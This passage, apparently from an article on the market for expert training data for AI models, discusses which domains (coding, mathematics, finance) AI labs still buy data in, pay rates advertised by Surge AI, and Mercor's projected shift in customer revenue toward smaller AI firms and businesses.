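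So far, demand hasn't simply fallen where models are strongest. Models are very good at programming, yet coding data is what Snorkel's customers want most. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought demand for mathematics might be shrinking, but another said it gets less emphasis because the tasks are easy to create and training on them does less to improve other abilities. Less than two months after Claude Opus 5 beat the 12 accountants with a perfect score, Surge AI was still advertising a median of $180 an hour for finance and accounting experts. That is too soon to rule out a later fall, and finance includes far more than closing a month's accounts.

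Mercor expects foundation-model companies' share of its revenue to fall from 91% to less than a third by 2030, as smaller AI companies and large businesses buy more. The foundation-model companies won't necessarily spend less. Mercor's total revenue would have to grow at least 2.7-fold for their spending to stay level, and it grew faster than that between 2025 and the middle of 2026.
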